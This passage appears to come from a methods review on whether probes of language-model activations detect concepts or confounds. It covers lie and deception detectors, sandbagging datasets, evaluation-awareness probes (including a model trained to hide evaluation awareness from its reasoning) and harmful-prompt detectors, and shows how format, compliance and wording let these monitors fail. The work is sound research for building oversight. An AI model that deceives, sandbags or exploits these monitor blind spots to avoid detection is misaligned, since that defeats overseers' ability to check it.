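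Ying and colleagues have stronger evidence on the five types of truth. Probes trained on one type worked on the others without joint training, so the types must share something the probes can use, whether truth or a confound. They also removed the general directions from the activations, along with directions shared by several domains, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still did well in their own domains, but their accuracy in other domains fell to nearly chance, as one would expect if the removed directions carried the shared information.

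The case is weaker for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, because the joint probe's training data included examples of both. A direction for literal truth can't be the whole explanation, since false statements count as dishonest in most of the domains, but true ones do in the inverted domain. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the domain-specific directions, its preference for correct answers usually rose slightly, whereas steering along the general direction lowered it slightly. They define a truth direction by whether it separates true from false, so a combination would still qualify and could be useful for monitoring. They also warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

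To find out whether a joint probe has learned something general, a researcher has to test it on a domain outside its training data. The 69.2% reported by Liu and colleagues and the poor results of Azizian and colleagues with six training tasks both come from such tests. The two results are compatible, since Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets and their probes still fell short of the ceiling. The new domain should also differ in more than subject. In *Rift* (2026), all six transfers between subjects had an AUC of 1.000, but the examples shared a template that the probe may have detected instead of deception.

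### An earlier case of partial transfer

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) had already raised the same problem with maps in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. A model could have a separate feature for each country without representing geography. A probe could still place every city at the centre of its country by giving each country's feature the right weight, but the map would then come from the probe's training labels rather than from the model.

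Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out whole countries, states, boroughs and periods. They measured the share of places or events whose predictions were closer to the correct answer than the prediction for the target itself, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

| Group held out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group held out | Advantage over chance lost |
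|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% |
| US states | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% |
| New York boroughs | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Centuries (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% |
| Decades (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% |
| Years (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% |

A probe that relied only on country features would have no information about where to place a held-out country. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes put held-out countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. They take this as weak evidence that the model represents geography while the probe memorises how to convert that representation into coordinates. They note that the model might instead have features for larger regions, which would also help the probe to place a held-out country.

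Holding out types of artwork, such as books or films, produced a different kind of error. The error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the probe still put the works in nearly the right order. Its dates were off because different types of work cluster in different periods. For a probe that predicts a number, this is equivalent to a shifted threshold in a classifier.

### When the label changes meaning

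An AUC far below 0.5 can mean that the labels have changed meaning. The 0.28 from expectation-inverted lying becomes 0.72 if the scores are reversed, so the probe still had useful information about the other domains. In a more extreme example from Jayabahu, the true bit and the answer that the model should give are always the same for allies and opposite for rivals, so the two labels are identical when the training data contain only allies. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, a probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals, while probes trained on both had an AUC of 1.000.

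The second result shows that the model still represented the truth despite the low score. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the second set of probes also had twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a copy of it.

Datasets can also use the same word for different behaviours. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), one test set counts a response as a lie when the model denies knowing a user's gender after instructions to keep it secret. Another counts a wrong answer to a question about biological or cyber weapons as a lie if the model previously gave a different answer. A probe could detect one kind of lie well and miss the other even if it relies on no confound.

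Labels may also fail to match what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may never have learned where Bissau is, so "The city of Bissau is in Congo" may be neither true nor false according to what it has learned. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some of them about invented things. Common true/false probes transferred poorly between these subjects and often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. A probe with a third category, "neither", transferred better. The comparison puts the true/false probes at a disadvantage because their training included no examples of the third category, but it shows why obscure facts can lower a score. Before testing a probe, a researcher can ask the model each question several times and keep only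 the facts it consistently gets right.

### Deception probes on five small models

The test of deception probes on small models shows how several explanations can fit the same drop in score. It followed a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on deceptive responses. The small-model test used five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of Apollo's datasets: role-played deception, concealed insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two.

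Each model's mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, but the mean over the 30 transfers between datasets was 0.468. In all five transfers from role-play to sandbagging, the AUC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Without these five transfers, the mean was about 0.52, which is still close to chance.

A shifted threshold can't explain these results, since they are AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold. The sandbagging examples weren't too hard to classify either, since the ceiling on that dataset was 0.99 to 1.00. But even the smallest model reached this ceiling, which suggests that the probes used something easier to detect than deception. Formatting is one possibility, since the role-play examples were free conversations and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers.

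The labels could also explain the drop. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them. "Deceptive" therefore describes what the larger model did, and a small model may not know enough to notice that an answer is deliberately wrong. Each probe also had only one training dataset, with as few as 171 examples, so lack of variety could have contributed.

Rewriting the role-play examples as multiple-choice questions would help separate these explanations. If probes trained on the rewritten examples transferred well to sandbagging, the difference in format was probably the main cause of the drop. If they still failed, the researcher could have the small models generate their own honest and deceptive answers, so that the labels describe the model being probed.

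### Harder examples or a changed relationship

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide a drop into parts. Their method compares the training and test data on the kinds of example that are common in both. Suppose a probe has the following error rates:

- 10% on new examples from the training groups
- 14% on those that resemble examples in the held-out group
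- 20% on held-out examples that resemble the training groups
- 32% on the whole held-out group.

The error rises by 22 points in total. Of these, 4 come from the held-out group having more examples of the kinds that were already difficult. Another 6 come from a change in how the label relates to the features, since the error rises even on examples similar to those in the training groups. The remaining 12 come from examples unlike those in the training groups. Cai and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each part. Giving difficult examples more weight in training may help with the first. The second may require new labels or different features, and the third requires more data like the unfamiliar examples.

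The method needs enough overlap between the training and held-out examples, which raw activations may not provide. Fomin's classifier, for instance, identified a prompt's source dataset with 89% accuracy. If almost no held-out examples resemble the training data, the method attributes nearly the whole drop to unfamiliarity. A researcher can instead compare the examples on a few simpler properties, such as length, topic and the model's confidence in its answer.

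### Choosing between the explanations

Several explanations can apply to the same drop. The checks near the top of this table need little or no new data, so it makes sense to start there.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | Compare AUC with accuracy, then reset the threshold on a few labelled examples | AUC holds up within the group, and accuracy recovers |
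| Harder or noisier examples | Measure the within-group ceiling and check that it isn't limited by too little training data | The ceiling is nearly as low as the held-out score |
| Too little variety | Add training groups, keeping the total size fixed and the test group held out | The held-out score rises with the number of groups |
| Different meaning of the label | Relabel a sample from each group by one standard | The score recovers with the new labels |
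| Confound | Test examples in which the suspected confound and the construct disagree | The probe's scores follow the confound |
| Different encoding | Balance known confounds within every group, then train on varied groups and test on one left out | The ceiling stays high, but transfer stays poor |

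## When the score holds: confounds that every corpus shares

A probe that scores as well on held-out groups as on a random split may still rely on a confound that all the groups share. For example, if advanced learners wrote longer essays in all nine learner corpora, the probe could rely on essay length, and testing on a tenth corpus from a similar exam wouldn't reveal it either.

A pass on held-out data is weaker evidence that a probe reads the construct if a probe that reads a confound would often pass too. Suppose a researcher thinks a probe is equally likely to read the construct or one confound, and expects a construct probe to pass 95% of the time. If the confound predicts the label equally well in every group, a confound probe might pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the researcher's confidence that the probe reads the construct from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%. If the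 confound's correlation with the label reverses in some groups, a confound probe might pass only 2% of the time, and a pass raises that confidence to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.02) ≈ 98%.

### Tests that look like tests

For evaluation-awareness probes, prompt format is a shared confound that is hard to avoid. Most test prompts come from benchmarks, which tend to use short, self-contained questions, often with lettered options. Everyday requests to a chatbot rarely look like this, so a probe that learns to recognise the layout of one benchmark can also do well on another.

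*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) notes that earlier probes had transferred to held-out datasets, but that these datasets rarely separated evaluation from benchmark format. Devbunova therefore varied the two independently. The everyday prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and a language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The tests in conversational form used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

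The usual kind of probe trains only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests. Devbunova compared it with a probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
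| Opening lines from MuTual | test | conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | everyday | conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | everyday | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracks the format in every row. A different threshold wouldn't help, because 94.5% of the rewritten requests score above the current threshold and none of the MuTual lines do. The AUC for separating the MuTual lines from the rewritten requests is therefore at most 0.055.

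Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova sampled ShareGPT requests to match the lengths of the benchmark questions (the medians were 113 and 248 characters before matching). Formal language doesn't explain it either, because the usual probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation when the language model rewrote them in an academic tone but kept them free-form. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included an answer, and removing it raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%.

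Training on all four kinds of prompt cut the error on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%, but this is weak evidence that the new probe detects evaluation. Devbunova tested it on a random fifth of the same four sets. In both formats, all the everyday prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the subjects people bring to ChatGPT, which would make the source of the text a new shared confound. The random split also means that a request can be in the training data while its rewritten version is in the test data.

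Both probes were also tested on 920 prompts from new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither classified any of them as evaluation. These prompts are tests, but most are worded as plain requests. The result is consistent with the usual probe detecting layout, and suggests that the other probe hasn't learned a general concept of evaluation.

The labels are also only approximate. The first line of a MuTual dialogue, without the question that normally follows, gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, so the usual probe may have been right to classify these lines as everyday use. And a model might well think a request with four lettered options is a test. The experiment shows that the usual probe follows benchmark format on this one model, but not whether the model itself uses the format to judge whether it is being tested.

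### Matched training pairs, unmatched test prompts

Another way to keep format from shaping a probe is to train it on pairs of prompts that differ only in how they describe the situation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 such pairs from an earlier study to build a probe direction. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

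Heidari and colleagues tested this direction on real user requests from the WildChat collection and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect surface features, because the two prompts in each training pair match in topic, style and length.

But Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts, which come from MASK and WildChat, differ in all three respects. A direction built from the words "AI evaluator" may include anything the model associates with evaluators, such as exam-like phrasing, and those associations alone could separate the two datasets. Matched training pairs keep topic and length from influencing the direction, but activations along it can still vary with the topic and length of the test prompts.

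The results for Nemotron, one of the six models, show why it is useful to test on several benchmarks. When the researchers averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in each prompt, the AUC in the middle layers was about 0.3. They had set the decision rule on maths and trivia benchmarks, and its accuracy on MASK was below chance. They infer that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark. A direction that represented being tested should place all benchmarks on the same side of everyday chat.

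Test data for refusal is also easy to separate. The word-counting classifier that Noël used on the evaluation-awareness items did equally well, with an AUC of 0.993, on a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions used to test refusal directions. Noël also compared directions for both concepts with meaningless ones built by shuffling the labels. The real direction scored at least two standard deviations above the meaningless ones in only three of 11 combinations of model and concept.

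A better test needs labels for how the model interpreted each prompt, rather than for where the prompt came from. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) created such labels by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation. The fine-tuning also trained the model to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, it used the sign in fewer than 1% of its answers on every dataset tested this way.

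The researchers then checked whether probes could predict the sign within a single dataset, where recognising the dataset can't help. A direction built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.477 on WildChat, and 0.494 and 0.443 on two evaluation-awareness datasets. It reached 0.931 on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, but every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The median over the four datasets was 0.485. The best of ten probes had a median of 0.661, but it was also close to chance on the two evaluation-awareness datasets.

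One would expect this if the 16-pair direction mostly distinguishes benchmarks from chat. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Qwen3.5-27B was not among the six models in the matched-pairs study. The section sign also captures only one kind of evaluation awareness. When the system prompt stated the model's family, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that it mainly tracks cues that a prompt is a test question, not suspicion about a request's purpose.

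### Lie detectors that follow compliance

Datasets for lie detection can share a confound even when they have no format or topic in common. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a true answer is usually also the one the model is more likely to give and the one that follows its training. Collecting more true and false statements on new topics doesn't remove this confound.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for cases where these properties come apart. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of somebody whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from *Harry Potter*. This gave 8,916 responses.

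The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety, because a false answer can mislead a user whatever role the model is playing. If lying instead means contradicting the beliefs of the current role, a probe that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs is working correctly.

They tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that they had adapted to chat. On Llama-3.3-70B, most of these had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. These scores may not show successful transfer to a held-out dataset, even though the questions and roles were new to the probes, because the system prompt gave away the label. Every true answer came with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one with a prompt describing a role. The true answer was also the more likely of the two in 83% of pairs.

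The researchers then placed both answers after the prompt describing the role. They also built three smaller test sets, each of which sets truth against one suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. By the last round, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one in every example.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves open whether she will say so.
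- **Compliance.** The system prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Other examples ask for round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give away the label.

These AUCs measure how well five of the earlier probes, and a new one the researchers trained, rank true answers above false ones on Llama-3.3-70B.

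| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
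| 129,776 true and false chat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on simple statements scores a nearly perfect 0.982 when truth is set against likelihood, but only 0.621 when truth is set against a persona's belief. On compliance it scores 0.070, which means it ranks a wrong answer in the correct brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets 93% of the time. A researcher who tested only likelihood would have concluded that the probe was robust.

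Compliance confounded all but one of the earlier probes, although their training data ranged from statements about cities to role-played deception. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but only 0.196 on the original role-play responses, so on those it usually ranked true answers below false ones. Holding out one of these training sets at a time would probably not have revealed the problem, because in all of them lying also departs from the honest behaviour the model has learned.

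Placing an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it might confuse a probe. The researchers checked this by putting both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. The probe that reads replies to "Did you lie?" then had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.328 after the role prompt, so the mismatch can't be the main cause of its failure.

The new probe is trained on simple statements and their negations, like the chat version of the earlier probe, and also on questions where the instructions require a wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction and the model is very unlikely to give it. The new training data raised the AUC after the role prompt from 0.885 to 0.976, and the AUC on the compliance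 test from 0.105 to 1.000.

The new training data also added chemical symbols as a third topic, but a version without that topic reached 0.975 after the role prompt. The improvement therefore came from breaking the link between truth and compliance, not from the added topic.

The new probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, since truth conflicts with both in its training data. Its scores on role-play are more informative, although truth conflicts with likelihood and compliance there too. A probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had AUCs of at least 0.99 on all three tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the role prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of confounds they haven't identified. Their own probe did worst on fictional roles, with an AUC of 0.693 for the wizard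 on Gemma 3 27B.

### A template in three sources out of four

Sources by different authors can also share wording that a researcher added to them. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences. Shi took scenarios from four existing sources and added a question to each. Questions about rules typically began "Given the social rule that", while questions about consequences began "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved".

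When Shi held out each source in turn, accuracy was 100% on two, 90% on a third, and 51.7% on the fourth. The fourth, a set of excuses for not doing one's duty, was the only source in which both kinds of question began with the same words, "Given that". The held-out test exposed the reliance on wording only through this source, where the wording no longer matched the label. Shi's summary figure of 96.7% leaves this source out, and including it lowers the average to 85.4%.

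Shi also wrote 32 new items that avoided the phrasing of the training questions, and compared the probe with classifiers that use only the text:

| Classifier | New items from the original sources | 32 newly worded items |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 59.4% |
| Counts of single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Counts of word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-picked keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The probe got 19 of the 32 items right, and guessing would do at least as well almost one time in five. Half of the new items were about law, so unfamiliar subject matter may have contributed to the drop. Still, the word counts also reached 100% on the original sources, so the probe's perfect score on those sources is not evidence that it had found anything beyond the template. The keyword list did better than the probe on the new items because a question needs some words to signal that it is about rules or consequences.

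The probe directions from the four folds had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.90 with the direction trained on all the sources, and Shi interprets this as a sign of a stable representation. But any two folds share half the sources, and most sources use the same template, so a probe that had learned the template would also have a stable direction. Even the fold with an accuracy of 51.7% had a similarity of 0.835.

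### Averages that hide a reversal

A confound can also reverse for some of the examples inside a held-out group without lowering the group's average much. Suppose a held-out corpus has 1,000 essays, and topic points to the correct level in 800 of them and to the wrong level in the other 200. One probe relies on topic moderately and another relies on it heavily:

| Probe | 800 essays where topic helps | 200 essays where topic misleads | All 1,000 |
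|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate reliance on topic | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Heavy reliance on topic | 95% | 30% | 82% |

The second probe has the better held-out score, although it is wrong about 70% of the essays in which topic misleads.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for this pattern in standard datasets of images and online comments. They trained between 710 and 4,200 classifiers for each task and compared accuracy on the training distribution with accuracy on a held-out domain. The two accuracies usually rise together, and some researchers have taken this to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues searched each held-out domain for a subset of examples that made the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible.

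For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 held-out images. But it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, so the classifiers that did better on the training hospitals tended to do worse on most of the held-out images. For classifying comments as toxic, the correlation was negative on a subset of nearly half the held-out comments. For drawings and photographs of objects, the largest subset with a negative correlation was only 6% of the held-out images.

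A search like this might find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on classifiers that weren't used to choose it. On X-rays, the negative correlation also persisted when these classifiers came from different network families. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. The selected examples therefore weren't just the hardest or mislabeled ones.

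The search doesn't identify the spurious feature, though the subset it selects sometimes offers a clue. In wildlife camera photographs, the selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the images left out resembled the training data, with a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, only slightly more than the 61% overall.

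These were complete classifiers, not probes on a frozen model, so the size of the subsets may not carry over to probes, but the basic check does. When a researcher suspects a particular confound, it is enough to split each held-out group into examples where the confound agrees with the label and examples where it doesn't, and score the two parts separately. When there is no obvious suspect, the researcher can train several hundred probes with different layers, penalties and training groups, since each takes little compute, and run the same kind of search. The researcher should keep some of these probes out of the search to check whatever it finds.

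### When a pass is strong evidence

Before relying on a good held-out score, a researcher can measure how well the suspected confound predicts the label in each group by itself. For length, this means ranking the texts by length and calculating the AUC. Here are invented results for a proficiency probe on three held-out corpora, with two possibilities for how length is related to level:

| Held-out corpus | Probe | Length alone, if the link is stable | Length alone, if the link varies |
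|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

If the link between essay length and proficiency is stable across the corpora, a probe that mostly measures length could produce all three scores. But if advanced learners write shorter essays than beginners in corpus C, the probe's 0.85 there is strong evidence that it doesn't depend mainly on length. A corpus like B, where the link disappears, is less decisive than one where it reverses, but still much more useful than another corpus like A.

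This comparison only works for confounds that somebody has thought of. For the others, a researcher has to rely on varied groups. Corpora that different people collected for different purposes are less likely to share a quirk than corpora from one team. But collecting whatever corpora are available is a slow way to find one that reverses a confound. If a confound reverses in one corpus out of ten, nine randomly chosen corpora have a 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% chance of including no reversal, and getting that chance below 5% would take 29 corpora. It is usually quicker to find or build one group in which the suspected link is reversed, as von Klinski and colleagues did with the brackets.

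A group of examples in which the confound doesn't match the construct helps only if its score is reported separately. If a probe has an AUC of 0.90 on eight corpora and 0.20 on the ninth, its average is 0.82. That could look like a small generalisation gap, although the ninth corpus may be the only one in which the confound and the construct differ.

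## Finding the confound and training a probe without it

Suppose a probe has failed on held-out groups, and neither a shifted threshold, harder examples nor inconsistent labels explain it. A researcher can then look for the confound and try to train a probe that doesn't use it:

1. Train a classifier that sees only the text, using the same folds as the probe.
2. Name a specific cue that the probe may be using.
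3. Change that cue while keeping the construct fixed, then change the construct while keeping the cue fixed.
4. Retrain the probe on data in which the cue and the construct vary independently.
5. Test the new probe on groups that played no part in the first four steps.

The researcher has to set the groups for the last step aside at the start.

### Probes that missed nearly every harmful request

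Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, carried out several of these steps on probes for malicious prompts. They probed the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. With one harmless and one malicious dataset and a random split, accuracy was above 98% on every model. They then tested the probes on three datasets absent from training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. Here are the accuracies for two of the models:

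| Model | Malicious training data | Random split | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |

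No probe on any of the seven models detected more than 31% of HarmBench or 44% of AdvBench.

These figures don't show whether the probes also ranked the prompts badly, because each of the three unseen datasets has only one label and the threshold was fixed. In the first row, the probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of HarmBench. If the HarmBench prompts all scored just below the threshold, they would still rank above the other 89.8% of Dolly, for an AUC of 0.90. If they all scored lower than every Dolly prompt, the AUC would be 0. Both datasets were new to the probe, so computing the AUC between them would show how well it ranked unseen prompts.

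### The text-only baseline

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from individual words and short word sequences. Their accuracy on random splits ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A probe's near-perfect score on such a split is therefore little evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

But the researchers compared the probes with the word-count classifiers only on random splits. If the word-count classifiers also failed on HarmBench, that would fit with both kinds of classifier having learned the same superficial cues. If they did well there, the vocabulary of harmful requests must carry over between datasets, and the probe's failure would need another explanation.

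Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on new data in *Structured but Silent* and got a more favourable result for probes. Their probes predict whether a request to an AI agent needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing would score 12.5%.

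The main test had 920 requests, including some from subject areas and benchmarks absent from training. A second test had 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title makes a live inventory lookup seem necessary, but the answer is in the request.

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording | Drop in points |
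|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% | 30–34 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% | 45 |
| The same, plus character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% | 50 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% | 47 |

The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, so the probes were using information in the activations that these classifiers couldn't get from the text. But the probes also lost about a third of their accuracy, so they still relied partly on misleading cues.

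The results for the separate questions are weaker. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe beat the best text classifier by only six requests out of 77 on outside information and eight out of 70 on processing. Its clearest success was on changes to the world, where it got 71 out of 73 right and the best text classifier got 58. But that label depends by definition on the verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. A probe could therefore get the label right by recognising the relevant verbs.

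### Naming the cue

A hypothesis about what the probe relies on should be a rule that a computer can apply to every example, such as "the prompt is a question". "The probe relies on style" is too vague to test. The question rule is plausible in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, because the prompts in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, while those in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as malicious would do well on a random split of ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca but miss most of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. Before editing any text, a researcher can check how well the rule predicts the label in each dataset, and whether the probe makes the errors that the rule would make.

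*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such rules. It tests complete text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, but the procedure would suit probes too. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes cues as short pieces of code. The researchers keep a cue only if it predicts a label in two separate parts of the data. They then check whether the classifier wrongly predicts that label more often on examples where the cue is misleading than on examples without the cue. Finally, one language model edits the cue out of the text, and a second checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, it was using the cue.

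The last step is important because a classifier may ignore a cue that predicts the label well. In MNLI, for instance, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that doesn't show that a classifier trained on MNLI uses the word. Using edits, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both had the same training data. They confirmed none for classifiers of positive and negative reviews, and training against the suspected cues anyway didn't help.

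### Changing the cue and the construct separately

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence pattern. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to break up the sentence pattern, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

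For HarmBench and Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of prompts that the probe labelled malicious were approximately as follows:

| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99% | not measured |
| Harmless | 79% | 2% |

Replacing the harmful content lowered the share by 20 points, and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 77, so the probe responded much more to phrasing than to content.

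Testing the probe on harmful requests paraphrased by GPT-4o, the missing cell, would make the conclusion safer. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, and the probe may label anything in GPT-4o's style harmless. If the probe misses these requests, it depends on the original phrasing. If it flags them, it can detect harmful content in unfamiliar phrasing, and the 79% means only that the original phrasing is enough to trigger it. Reading a sample of the edits would also help, since some rewritten prompts may still be harmful and others, like the one about bread, are odd English.

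Vocabulary was a second cue. The probes gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

### Comparing directions

A quicker check, which requires no rewriting, is to train one probe for the label and another for the suspected shortcut, then compare their weight vectors. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried this on two models with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify text. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the results may not carry over to probes on frozen models.

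Singh planted two shortcuts in film reviews. In one, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third shortcut occurs naturally in MNLI, where a sentence that shares many words with another is more likely to follow from it. In each case, 99% of the training examples fitted the shortcut.

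Singh argues that a shortcut harms a probe when its direction lines up with the label's direction. With capitals, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.28 in one model and 0.23 in the other, and accuracy was 30 and 37 points lower, respectively, on normal text than on text with the shortcut. With speaker prefixes, the similarity was below 0.01, although a probe could detect the prefix from the activations almost perfectly.

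But accuracy fell by 14.0 and 11.5 points with speaker prefixes, nearly as much as with shared words (15.0 and 13.0 points). A shortcut can therefore be harmful even when the similarity is low. The weighted similarity that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes might be a better guide.

Singh also added a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the two directions apart. This raised accuracy on text without the shortcut when the shortcut was capitals or shared words, but not when it was speaker prefixes. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, which is unlikely for separate training runs, so the result needs replication.

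### Training data that separate the two

In the essay corpus from the first worked example, topic agrees with the label in 950 of the 1,000 essays, and the probe gives it a weight of 2.94. If topic agreed with the label in only half of them, its weight would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the probe would use only sentence structure.

The researcher could get there by keeping all 50 essays in which topic and label disagree and only 50 of the others, but this discards 90% of the data. Another way is to keep everything and give each of the 50 exceptions 19 times the weight of an ordinary essay. The effective sample size is then

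(950 + 50 × 19)² / (950 + 50 × 19²) = 190

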